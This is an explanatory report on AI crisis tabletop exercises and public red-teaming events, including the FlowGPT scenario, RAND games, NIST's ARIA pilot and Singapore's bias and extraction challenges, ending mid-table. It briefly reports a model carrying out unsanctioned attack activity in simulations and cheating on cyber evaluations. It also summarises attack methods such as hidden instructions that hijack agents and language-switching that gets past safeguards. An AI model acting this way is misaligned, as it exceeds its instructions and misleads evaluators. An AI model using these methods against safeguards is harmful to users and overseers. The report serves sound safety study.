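# AI crisis exercises with non-technical participants: how they are run and what they show about safety

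## What an AI crisis exercise is and what it tests

An AI crisis exercise is a session in which people play roles in an invented emergency involving artificial intelligence and decide how to respond. Governments, research institutes and AI companies hold these exercises to find out whether the institutions around an AI system could cope if it failed or someone misused it. Many participants are non-technical. Their expertise comes from making decisions, managing, regulating or being affected, and they do not need to know how to build or attack an AI model. A facilitator leads the discussion and keeps it to the exercise's questions. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what should change.

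In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes FlowGPT. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The team, from the policy research organisation RAND and its partners, grounded the exercises in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each exercise has two turns, each with its own briefing, discussion and decisions. In the second turn, a rival model appears that can do everything FlowGPT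 can but has few safety constraints. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that make it work, so its developer cannot withdraw it. Any influence the Cabinet had over the company it funded is now of little use.

The exercise tests the officials' decision-making around the model, FlowGPT. The participants do not use a model; the organisers wrote FlowGPT's behaviour in advance, and the officials cannot change it. They have to decide whether the attacks amount to a national crisis, whether ministers will act against a company they have funded, and how to judge the danger when the only assessment comes from that company. If the session goes badly, it will be because a threshold, an adviser or a plan was missing.

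### Three activities called red-teaming

People in the field often call such sessions "red-teaming", but they use the term for two quite different activities. In the military sense, a red team plays the enemy. According to Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help*, the Pentagon uses red-team exercises to anticipate hybrid warfare, which includes modelling an adversary and trying to predict how it will reason, plan and act.

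In technical red-teaming, specialists attack an AI system to find inputs or conditions that make it fail, such as a phrasing that gets a chatbot to give instructions it should withhold. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as a branch of ordinary software testing. Public red-teaming also tests a real model, but the testers are members of the public or experts in other fields, and they follow set rules. Such testing can draw on both the testers' perceptions and expert annotators' judgements, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in a pilot that combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing (NIST, 2025).

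Company executives may instead mean planning for the political and public reaction to an AI disaster. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, describes top figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms privately gaming out the revolt that would follow a catastrophic AI event. The article calls this planning "red-teaming", though it concerns Congress and public anger, and the article mentions no attack on any model. OpenAI's spokesperson described "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said the company does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

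Specialists also blur the distinction between red-teaming and table-top exercises. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treat them as separate ways for states to reduce misunderstandings, yet the passage on table-top exercises includes a proposal that a United Nations institute conduct "a red-teaming exercise" on autonomy in weapons. Readers can usually tell which is meant by what is being tested. Technical and public red-teaming test a real model, while a crisis exercise makes the model's failure part of the scenario and tests only the people and their arrangements.

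### The ladder of exercises

Emergency planners sort exercises by how much the participants do. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), classes seminars, workshops, tabletops and games as discussion-based. It classes drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises as operations-based. In these, staff respond to the scenario with real actions, such as starting communications or mobilising people and equipment.

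Suppose a government wanted to prepare for the FlowGPT attacks through a series of increasingly demanding exercises. At a seminar, a lawyer would explain to officials which ministry has the power to make a company suspend a model. At a workshop, the officials would produce something, ideally a written procedure for ordering a suspension. In a tabletop exercise, they would use the procedure to talk through an imaginary emergency. A game would often add rules and competing teams, perhaps with one playing the criminals, and the players would see the consequences of their moves.

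The exercises described so far don't require anyone to carry out a real task, such as making a phone call. In a drill, the duty officer might call the developer's emergency number at two in the morning so that the organisers can learn whether anyone answers. In a functional exercise, the crisis centre responds to simulated events in real time, but the movement of personnel and equipment is usually simulated too. A full-scale exercise involves many agencies and may move real people and equipment. A hospital, for example, might run a ward using paper records for a day. In FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, the time needed for planning and training increases from the seminar to the full-scale exercise.

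In FEMA's basic tabletop exercise, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced version, the facilitator introduces pre-scripted messages that change the situation, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. Exercise designers call these messages injects. They give participants news, evidence or pressure at planned moments. According to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), injects are meant to move the exercise forward and stimulate further action and discussion. An inject in the FlowGPT scene might be a call from a hospital that has lost its patient records.

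Almost all the AI crisis exercises on public record are tabletops. CISA held its first in June 2024, a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). CISA did not disclose what incident they simulated. RAND has since published the most results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour tabletop about a cyberattack by AI agents, systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as running software, with little human direction. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, draws on 26 further sessions between June 2025 and February 2026. Its *Infinite Potential* report on "societal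 warfare" adds seven more. RAND often calls these sessions games, but Smith and colleagues describe the common format as a tabletop exercise.

Smith and colleagues designed their tabletop exercise to need no preparation from participants, so that they could repeat it with many different groups. Tabletops also suit people in less technical roles, according to Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, and they take far fewer resources than exercises in a cyber range, a simulated environment for technical security practice. But FEMA recommends drills, rather than tabletops, for determining whether people can execute a plan as designed. A Cabinet that agrees to suspend FlowGPT during a tabletop has shown that it can reach the decision, but the exercise doesn't test whether the order would get to the right engineer or how many hours that would take.

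### Safety and trustworthiness as things to test

Engineers test a model's safety by examining what the model does, while a crisis exercise tests the safety of the arrangements around the model through fairly ordinary questions.

- **Detection.** Does anyone notice the failure and recognise it for what it is? Participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. Only in turn two, about a week later in game time, did they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it.
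- **Authority.** Who may declare an emergency, and who may give orders to a private company?
- **Information.** What do the decision-makers need to know, and who holds it? In a cyberattack much of it sits with the firms that own the affected networks.
- **Ability to stop the system.** Can anyone switch it off or cut its access, and what else stops working if they do? With an open-weight model nobody can recall the copies.
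- **Accountability.** Who answers for the decision to deploy the system, and for the decisions taken during the crisis?
- **Public communication.** Whom do the authorities warn, how specifically, and how soon?

Computer incident responders have been asking similar questions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia discussed gaps in preparedness and the division of responsibilities. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which covers the same work, reports that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions, so testing the model alone is not enough. Workshop participants also feared that agent failures might unfold faster than human responders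 can react. Tabletop exercises are one of the methods that could help identify the most pressing gaps. These findings are expert opinion about where the problems lie and do not measure how well any organisation would respond.

Trustworthiness is broader than safety. A widely used list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI comes from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST ties all seven to social and organisational behaviour as well as to data and algorithms, so an exercise without any working AI can still test some of them. The division in the table is an inference from NIST's definitions, not NIST's own classification.

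| NIST characteristic | Reach of an exercise | What participants can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Slight | Who steps in when the system cannot correct its own errors | Whether its outputs are accurate |
| Safe | Partial | Who may order a shutdown, and how they decide | Whether the shutdown works |
| Secure and resilient | Partial | How an organisation plans to carry on during an attack | Whether an attacker can get in |
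| Accountable and transparent | Strong | Who decides what, and who tells whom | Whether the developer's records are true |
| Explainable and interpretable | Slight | Whether officials can use the explanation they receive | Whether it matches the system's workings |
| Privacy-enhanced | Slight | What data people agree to share under pressure | Whether the system leaks data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Slight | Whose losses the group notices | Whether the outputs are biased |

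Crisis exercises fit NIST's accountability and transparency characteristics most closely, because NIST's wording there covers people's decisions as well as the technology. It includes who made the decisions about deployment and use, how and when they made them, and how an operator learns that the system has caused harm. Under safety, NIST mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, and the ability of humans to intervene in it. A tabletop exercise can show that three agencies each believe another one holds that power, but not whether the shutdown mechanism works. NIST also warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and even a ministry that has rehearsed well can be relying on an inaccurate model.

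The list may change, because NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The entry on fairness seems most likely to change. The entries on accountability and human intervention, which matter most to a crisis exercise, have no obvious connection with those subjects.

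### The method before AI

Armed forces played through imaginary crises long before AI chatbots became a concern, and civilian institutions adopted the practice. Crisis Response Journal mentions RAND war games on antimicrobial resistance and climate change, and others in Singapore on urban development. Today's AI exercises descend most directly from exercises about nuclear weapons. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or other countries, and prompted them to work out a policy response. This became RAND's Day After method, in which a group faces a crisis, sees it develop, and then asks what it should have done earlier.

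Two years later RAND applied the method to attacks on computer systems. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. In the scenario, set around the turn of the century, Iran and the United States were in conflict, Saudi Arabia was under threat, and attackers targeted the information systems that run such things as power grids and money flows. Molander and his colleagues thought the format suited a subject that was new and, for the typical policymaker, technically hard. Participants widely agreed that the government had to decide who was in charge, and the study's first recommendation was to place that leader in the Executive Office of the President.

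They looked for a consensus on how grave the threat was and reported finding none. They did notice that participants' views of the problem shifted during an exercise, and they compared this with their own experience of finding more hard problems without solutions as they spent more time on the subject. The 1995 runs can't show whether participants' views shifted because they were learning or because they had spent a few hours in a frightening story.

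In 2018 researchers called for red-teaming and tabletop exercises to cover the political effects of AI, and the first role-plays about AI date from about the same time. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) later studied one of these games, Intelligence Rising. Smith and colleagues then applied the Day After pattern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, though experts dispute the definition. They argue that the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be very large but nobody can say what form they will take. In their view, policy will more probably grow out of particular crises. Officials can still prepare beforehand, and a game helps them do so when the important factors in a problem, and the relations between them, are unclear.

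In each of the four runs, 10 to 16 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of the President's senior security advisers. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The researchers noted which issues the participants tried to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks they found missing. A playbook is a prepared plan that sets out who does what in a given kind of crisis.

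## What a crisis exercise shows and what technical red-teaming shows

Smith and colleagues could find out which playbooks a government lacks because they had people play the government. Attacking a chatbot would not have shown them this. A ministry may also want to know whether the chatbot it has just bought will give one citizen's records to another. A tabletop discussion cannot settle that, so someone has to try to get the records out of the chatbot.

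An organisation can choose a method by considering what it would have to fix if the results were bad. It needs technical or public red-teaming if engineers would have to change the model or the software around it, and a crisis exercise if the fix would be a legal power, a duty rota or a telephone number. The entries in the table are generalisations, and some events differ from them.

| | Technical red-teaming | Public red-teaming | Crisis exercise |
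|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | One version of a model or application | The same, in the hands of people closer to its users | People and their arrangements during an invented failure |
| Evidence | Attacks that worked, and how often | Conversations that testers flag and annotators judge | Decisions, disagreements and gaps that observers write down |
| Repeatability | High for scripted tests, lower for human attackers | Moderate, since each crowd tries different things | Low, since each group has a different discussion |
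| Cost | Specialists' time; scripts are cheap to run again | Recruitment, training and a great deal of annotation | Preparation, and a few hours of senior people's time |
| Who can take part | People who know how to attack models | Anyone who can follow the rules and recognise a bad answer | People who would hold the roles in a real crisis, or can play them |
| Meaning of a "pass" | These attackers did not break this version in the time they had | These testers found few failures of the kind they were looking for | This group reached workable decisions in this story |

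The last row matters most because it is easy to read too much into a pass. An exercise cannot show that a model is safe, and a ministry may still not know whom to call in a crisis even if the model passes its tests.

### The ARIA pilot

Public red-teaming falls between crisis exercises and technical red-teaming. NIST tried it in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to the *ARIA Program Companion Document*, the aim was to observe what happens when people use AI applications rather than rely on predictions.

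The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the public round online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Humane Intelligence had invited lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and regulators as well as AI researchers and security specialists. The round was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players score by making a system do something it shouldn't.

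The players tested three large language models, which are AI systems that produce text, in three scenarios. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. NIST chose these mild subjects to stand in for more serious risks. A recipe with a forbidden ingredient represents the risks of personalised services, such as harmful bias. An imaginary landmark represents any falsehood that a model states with confidence, and a spoiler represents private or dangerous information.

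*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a NIST pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications in total. NIST used three kinds of test: a fixed script of questions, red-teamers trying to break the application, and field testers using it for the task. In its example results, NIST used annotators' judgements and testers' questionnaires to give three of the applications a risk score out of ten, where higher is worse.

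| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Film and television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so each row should be read separately. The travel adviser scored almost perfectly on the scripted questions, but people then found more problems with it. The meal planner got its worst score by far on the scripted questions. The shortness of the scripts may explain part of these differences. NIST asked the travel adviser five questions about a trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore, and the meal planner eight questions, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. With so few questions, a few bad answers about nut allergies or coeliac disease could change the meal planner's score a lot.

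The field testers and the annotators also disagreed about risk. Field testers rated the travel adviser at 1.67 and annotators rated it at 3.06, with a similar gap for the meal planner. Either the field testers missed faults that a trained reader caught, or the annotators were stricter. Field testers gave the film and television guide a higher risk rating than annotators did, 5.00 against 3.58. They scored it at zero risk for spoiling endings, but rated it only middling for helpfulness and completeness. NIST's rules also count withholding permitted information as a failure, so an application can't pass by telling people very little.

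In a blog post, *ARIA AI Red Team Challenge*, one participant describes how the travel adviser gave them a route across the Dardanelles without explaining how to cross the water. "I believed nothing it said," the writer concludes. The writer knew there was a bridge at Istanbul, but a user who didn't might have rated the same answer as helpful.

Humane Intelligence then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second event, held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, where they attacked office software that four companies had submitted. Kennedy and colleagues describe a team from a broad spectrum of backgrounds. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 AI researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards, which suggests a group less like the general public. The government never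 released the results, reportedly for political reasons. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the team wrote a report and that it never appeared, and notes that this was January 2025, but does not give a reason. NIST has continued with the method and in September 2026 published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

### Singapore's multilingual challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran its own event with the same non-profit to find out whether models repeat cultural stereotypes when people in Asia use them in ordinary ways. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 people from nine countries took part in Singapore in November, and another 308 from seven countries took part online in December. They tested four models with code names, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere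 and AI Singapore.

Before testing any models, the participants coming to Singapore met in two online workshops, collected examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which kinds worried them most. The Indian group ranked caste first. The South Koreans added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese pointed to prejudice against young people in a society that gives older people more respect. The organisers used these discussions to choose five categories: gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, socioeconomic status, and an open category for concerns specific to one country.

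The rules discouraged hacking. Participants had to write as an ordinary user might, with at most three prompts per attempt and more points for using fewer, because IMDA wanted single questions it could reuse in an automated test. When a reply looked biased, the participant flagged it and gave a reason, and an annotator accepted or rejected the flag.

In a half-day session in Singapore, participants flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. A single prompt was enough to produce 86 per cent of the accepted replies. In the online round, participants flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887. Questions with a flattering slant worked particularly well, such as asking for China's richest city rather than its poorest.

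One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to provide relevant names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, each matched with a vice that fits a local stereotype, but a tester from elsewhere might have missed this.

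IMDA gave most attention to differences between languages. Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the flags in regional languages and 49 per cent of those in English, which IMDA interprets as a sign that safeguards hold up less well outside English. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages are shares of flagged replies. They measure how often an annotator agreed with a participant, which is a poor guide to how often a model gives a biased answer. In addition, IMDA's staff scored the English entries while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones, so stricter scoring in English could produce the same gap. IMDA calls the results indicative and acknowledges that participants' command of each language played a part. The figures also do not support a ranking of the four models, because participants put different questions to each.

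The organisers found annotation the hardest part of the project. They struggled to find people who knew each language and culture well enough, and the annotators ran short of time. Some annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" and would have preferred a sliding scale. Some prompts forced the model to pick which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and it may simply have picked whichever came first. IMDA advises anyone repeating the exercise to budget for annotation from the start, write clear guidance on borderline cases, and bring in experts on language and society before designing the tasks. The experts in this exercise also needed training and time to get used to the platform, since few of them knew how to evaluate a model.

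A second challenge, in January 2026, avoided some of these problems. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from fourteen countries trying to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, in English and in a language of their own. An attack succeeded if it extracted the text, so success no longer depended on an annotator's opinion, and IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts. The results show a real gap between languages for some kinds of attack, but English wasn't always safer. Attacks that exploited the way a model breaks text into fragments worked 22 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent in the regional languages, while attacks that relied on authority or social convention worked 38 per cent of the time in English and 26 per cent in the regional languages.

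In the most striking case, reported in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an application in English, but one simple question in Khmer worked at once. This comparison comes from only one participant and one application. Participants also found that the same prompt could produce the hidden text one time and a refusal another time.

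### What the non-technical testers added

In GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST says that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". It is harder to establish whether non-technical people reveal things that specialists would miss, because NIST's scores do not separate lay testers from specialists, and IMDA did not have a specialist team attack the same models for comparison.

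Singapore's individual cases are better evidence than its percentages. Besides the prisoners' names, one case involved a Thai idiom that people often use to describe someone clever or experienced. The Thai team falsely told a model that the idiom was an insult about stubborn old women, and the model repeated this as fact. A specialist who knew no Thai would have had no way to recognise the failure.

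But the people who found these things were seldom lay people in the ordinary sense. IMDA describes its 2024 invitees as mainly cultural and linguistic experts. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six from Japan came from bodies that included the country's AI Safety Institute, a national centre for research on language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association. The 2026 group included cybersecurity people, and everyone in it had hands-on training beforehand. The Singapore results support the value of local knowledge, which doesn't depend on whether a tester is an engineer or an official. An organisation recruiting testers should therefore look for people who know the setting where it will use the model, and would gain nothing by choosing them for their lack of technical training.

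### The quarrel over narrow testing

Both the American and the Singaporean events tested finished systems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) think red-teaming has gone wrong by focusing on such systems. They say it began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it. AI companies now mostly use it to look for flaws in the output of models they have already built, long after making the decisions that may cause the most trouble.

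They want a red team to follow a system through seven stages, from first idea to retirement. At the start, it would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. Before launch, it would ask whether the service would still partly work if an update failed. Once the system is running, it would ask whether incident procedures written for ordinary computer faults suit a failure that nobody can immediately classify as a security breach, a breakdown or a safety problem. Managers, lawyers and risk staff have as much to contribute to these questions as engineers, and several would fit easily into a crisis exercise.

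Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They ask who defines a harmful answer, and whether the organisers of such events are protecting the public or using it as a resource. Singapore's workshops partly addressed the first question, since participants chose the categories of bias, although IMDA chose bias as the subject.

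Majumdar and colleagues base their case on history and reasoning. They report no trial in which a broad red team prevented more harm than a narrow one, and they admit that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. A good argument for narrow red-teaming is that only tests on the model produce counts that other people can repeat and compare.

The strongest evidence for that defence comes from public competitions among skilled attackers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material such as emails and websites. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more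 capable ones were not consistently more secure. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, attacks that had beaten the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones, while the reverse was much less common. Discussion exercises can't support this kind of comparison, because no two groups of officials have the same conversation.

Gray Swan, which organised another contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published counts for individual models. Participants broke one version of Meta's Llama 3.3 in 4,951 of 76,228 chats, or 6.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* puts the models' rates at between 1.5 and 6.7 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude models the most robust. Those models are now old, but the same kind of figure could help a buyer choose between current ones.

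The counts still need careful interpretation. Gray Swan warns that an overall rate doesn't fully describe security, and that two models joined late and faced fewer attempts. CAISI's staff point out that evaluations have to keep changing because attackers do, so this year's score is a poor guide to next year's. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model's score may not reflect the ability the test was meant to measure.

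The argument for counting successful attacks seems right for choosing between models, and Majumdar and colleagues themselves recommend pairing red-teaming with systematic testing. But it doesn't answer their main complaint. At a 6.5 per cent success rate, a thousand chats like those in Gray Swan's contest would produce about 65 successful attacks, but the rate doesn't show what the organisation using the model would do about any of them.

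### One hazard, three methods

To study how criminals might use an AI model to break into hospital computers, a technical team would measure how often the model helps with requests it ought to refuse, and how far it gets in a simulated network. CAISI did something similar when it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. The DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending fraudulent emails, running malicious software and giving away login details. Tests can also reveal hazards that nobody had asked about. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Preventing a model from exceeding its instructions requires different safeguards from preventing criminals from misusing it.

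The technical report would give the hospital's managers a rate for one version of a model under specific conditions. They still wouldn't know whether their own staff would notice the intrusion, or whether the developer would call them if it noticed first. If the criminals were using an open-weight model, they could also have removed the safeguards the team measured.

Public red-teaming would need a substitute task, such as NIST's spoilers, because no responsible organiser can ask several hundred volunteers to produce working attack software. The event would then show which ordinary phrasings get past the safeguards, and in which languages, as the Khmer case did. It would show less about determined criminals, who will use brute force and work together, both of which IMDA's 2026 rules banned. A model that gives away the end of a film may also still refuse to help with an intrusion, and the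 pilot's scores don't show how closely the two are related.

Unlike either of these, the FlowGPT exercise by Shamir and colleagues examines what officials decide once the attacks have begun. But FlowGPT's abilities are invented. If real models can do less than FlowGPT, or already do more, the officials have practised for the wrong emergency, and they can't find that out from the session itself.

### Putting a measured failure into a scenario

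The methods can fill some of each other's gaps if the findings from one are used in the next. An exercise designer could begin with Singapore's finding on Khmer and imagine a benefits agency whose chatbot leaks personal records, but only to people who write in one minority language. The first inject is a complaint in that language, sent to a local office. Participants have to say who would read it and how long it would take to reach someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off. In the second inject, the developer replies that its engineers entered the same question and got a safe answer. This is plausible, since IMDA's testers saw identical prompts produce different results. The group must then decide whether to shut down a public service because of a fault that the developer can't reproduce.

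CAISI's finding that attacks can carry over from one model to another would make a good later inject. Players would learn that the weakness also affects two rival companies' products, and someone would have to warn them. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would pass reports of AI flaws to everyone affected. An exercise would show whether the officials know of any such centre, and whether a company would agree to tell its competitors. The unpublished CAMLIS report suggests another inject, in which a government team has already found the weakness but nobody outside has seen its findings.

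The designer should record which parts of the scenario are invented and which come from model tests, along with the model version and date of each test. Otherwise participants may leave believing that tests have demonstrated the whole scenario. Old test results also need replacing, because developers fix some failures and release models that fail in new ways.

A crisis exercise can also raise questions for technical testers. Suppose a cabinet's whole plan depends on the developer being able to cut off one criminal customer while hospitals keep their access. No one in the exercise can know whether that is possible. The after-action report should list it as something for engineers to test, and the next exercise can use the answer. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a similar two-way exchange between people who study an organisation and people who test its models.

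Officials can also watch a test before they take part in an exercise. Observers at the 2026 challenge in Singapore included an ASEAN working group on AI governance and government ministries from Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. A crisis exercise could open with a short demonstration of the failure its scenario is based on. It would be better to record the demonstration in advance, because the same prompt may produce a safe answer when run live.

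## Setting the question and choosing the format and participants

The organisers of a crisis exercise have to decide its purpose before they write a scenario or invite anyone. They may want to explore an unfamiliar problem, train the people who would deal with it, test a written plan, or persuade participants that a danger deserves their attention. The purpose affects who should come and how the facilitator should behave. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), a guide for organisations that run their own tabletops, says the facilitator should guide players "toward sound decisions". This is good teaching, but it would be a mistake in a test, because nobody could tell afterwards whether the players knew the plan or the facilitator had led them to it.

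### Four types of policy game

In a 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Bartels divided games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. According to Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, the type depends on whether the organisers want to understand a problem or address it, and whether research on the problem is at an early or mature stage. The examples in the table concern the benefits agency with the leaking chatbot.

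| Type | Aim and stage | What happens | A question for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Understand, early | Experts explain how they think the problem works and how it may develop | If the chatbot leaks records, which organisations become involved, and what does each need from the others? |
| Alternative conditions | Understand, mature | Groups make decisions under different conditions, and the organisers compare them | Do managers switch the chatbot off sooner if the warning comes from a regulator than if it comes from a claimant? |
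| Innovation | Address, early | Participants look for options outside current practice | How could the agency keep paying people for two weeks without the chatbot? |
| Evaluation | Address, mature | The organisers judge decisions against a standard | Does the duty team make the decision that the written procedure requires, and call the people it names? |

The question about alternative conditions requires the most participants. If one group hears from the regulator and another from the claimant, any difference between them may come from the people in each group rather than from what they heard. The agency would need several groups for each version, and few agencies can spare that many managers. Most would do better to begin with system exploration, as Smith and colleagues did with AGI.

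All four types collect information for somebody's policy. The scheme leaves out training and persuasion, although both are common reasons for holding an exercise. Lawfare lists teaching as one of the three main uses of wargames, alongside exploration and analysis. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, but also to explore possible futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

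An organisation can change the purpose of its exercises over a series. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to find out how companies and government could share information about incidents involving AI, and to put the lessons into a playbook. By the second exercise it had a draft, which it tested with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This order makes sense for an organisation with no plan, because it must explore the problem and draft a plan before it can test one.

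The wording of the question also limits the answer. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. A minister who asks "Are we ready for an AI crisis?" will probably get a list of subjects to study, but one who asks "Who can order the chatbot offline on a Sunday?" may get a name, or several names if the participants disagree.

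### When an exploration is reported as a test

An exercise designed to explore possibilities can easily be mistaken for a test once someone else describes it. The game Intelligence Rising can't validate alarm about runaway competition between AI developers, because its designers built that competition in. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* nevertheless introduced it as a project that "validates growing alarm" about such competition. Players represent governments and companies in conditions that resemble a race, and the designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The designers also ran the games and decided the outcomes of many of the players' moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, but add that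 the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates.

Their 43 games can still suggest how people reason once they believe they are in a race. This fits the Hoover Institution's view that wargames can show how and why players reached an outcome but don't predict what will happen in a crisis.

RAND's results can be misread in the same way. Some participants in the exercise about rogue AI agents thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A newspaper could easily report this as the US government failing an AI test, but the session had no pass mark. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are useful in an exploration, but in a test they would mean that the groups had faced different tasks. The participants' pessimism also came partly from the scenario, in which the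 agents had already spread through computer systems around the world.

Organisers can guard against the confusion by writing down, before the session, what result would count as a failure. For the benefits agency, failure might mean that nobody contacts the data protection officer before the end of the first turn. If the organisers can't name such a result, the exercise is exploratory, and the after-action report should describe what participants thought and wanted without grading them. If the exercise is meant to persuade, the organisers have chosen the story for its effect, so they shouldn't later cite the participants' alarm as evidence that the danger is real.

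### Five formats compared

In RAND's Day After exercise and CISA's AI tabletop, participants respond to an incident the organisers have written. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's game start before the crisis, which competing players help to bring about. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler describes playing the project's game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, gives the timings for that group's own session. HAIWIRE is a set of cards from IQT Labs, part of an American non-profit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies.

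CISA's ready-made packages follow a pattern, though the agenda varies by subject. In its *Supply Chain Winter Weather Tabletop Exercise* (2023), participants spend an hour each on the periods before, during and after the incident, then about 25 minutes on a closing discussion.

| Format | Playing time | People | Structure | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Day After exercise | 2 hours | 10 to 16 | Two turns; participants need no preparation | Smith and colleagues |
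| CISA's first AI tabletop | 4 hours | More than 50 | Discussion of an incident; three modules in CISA's standard package | CISA |
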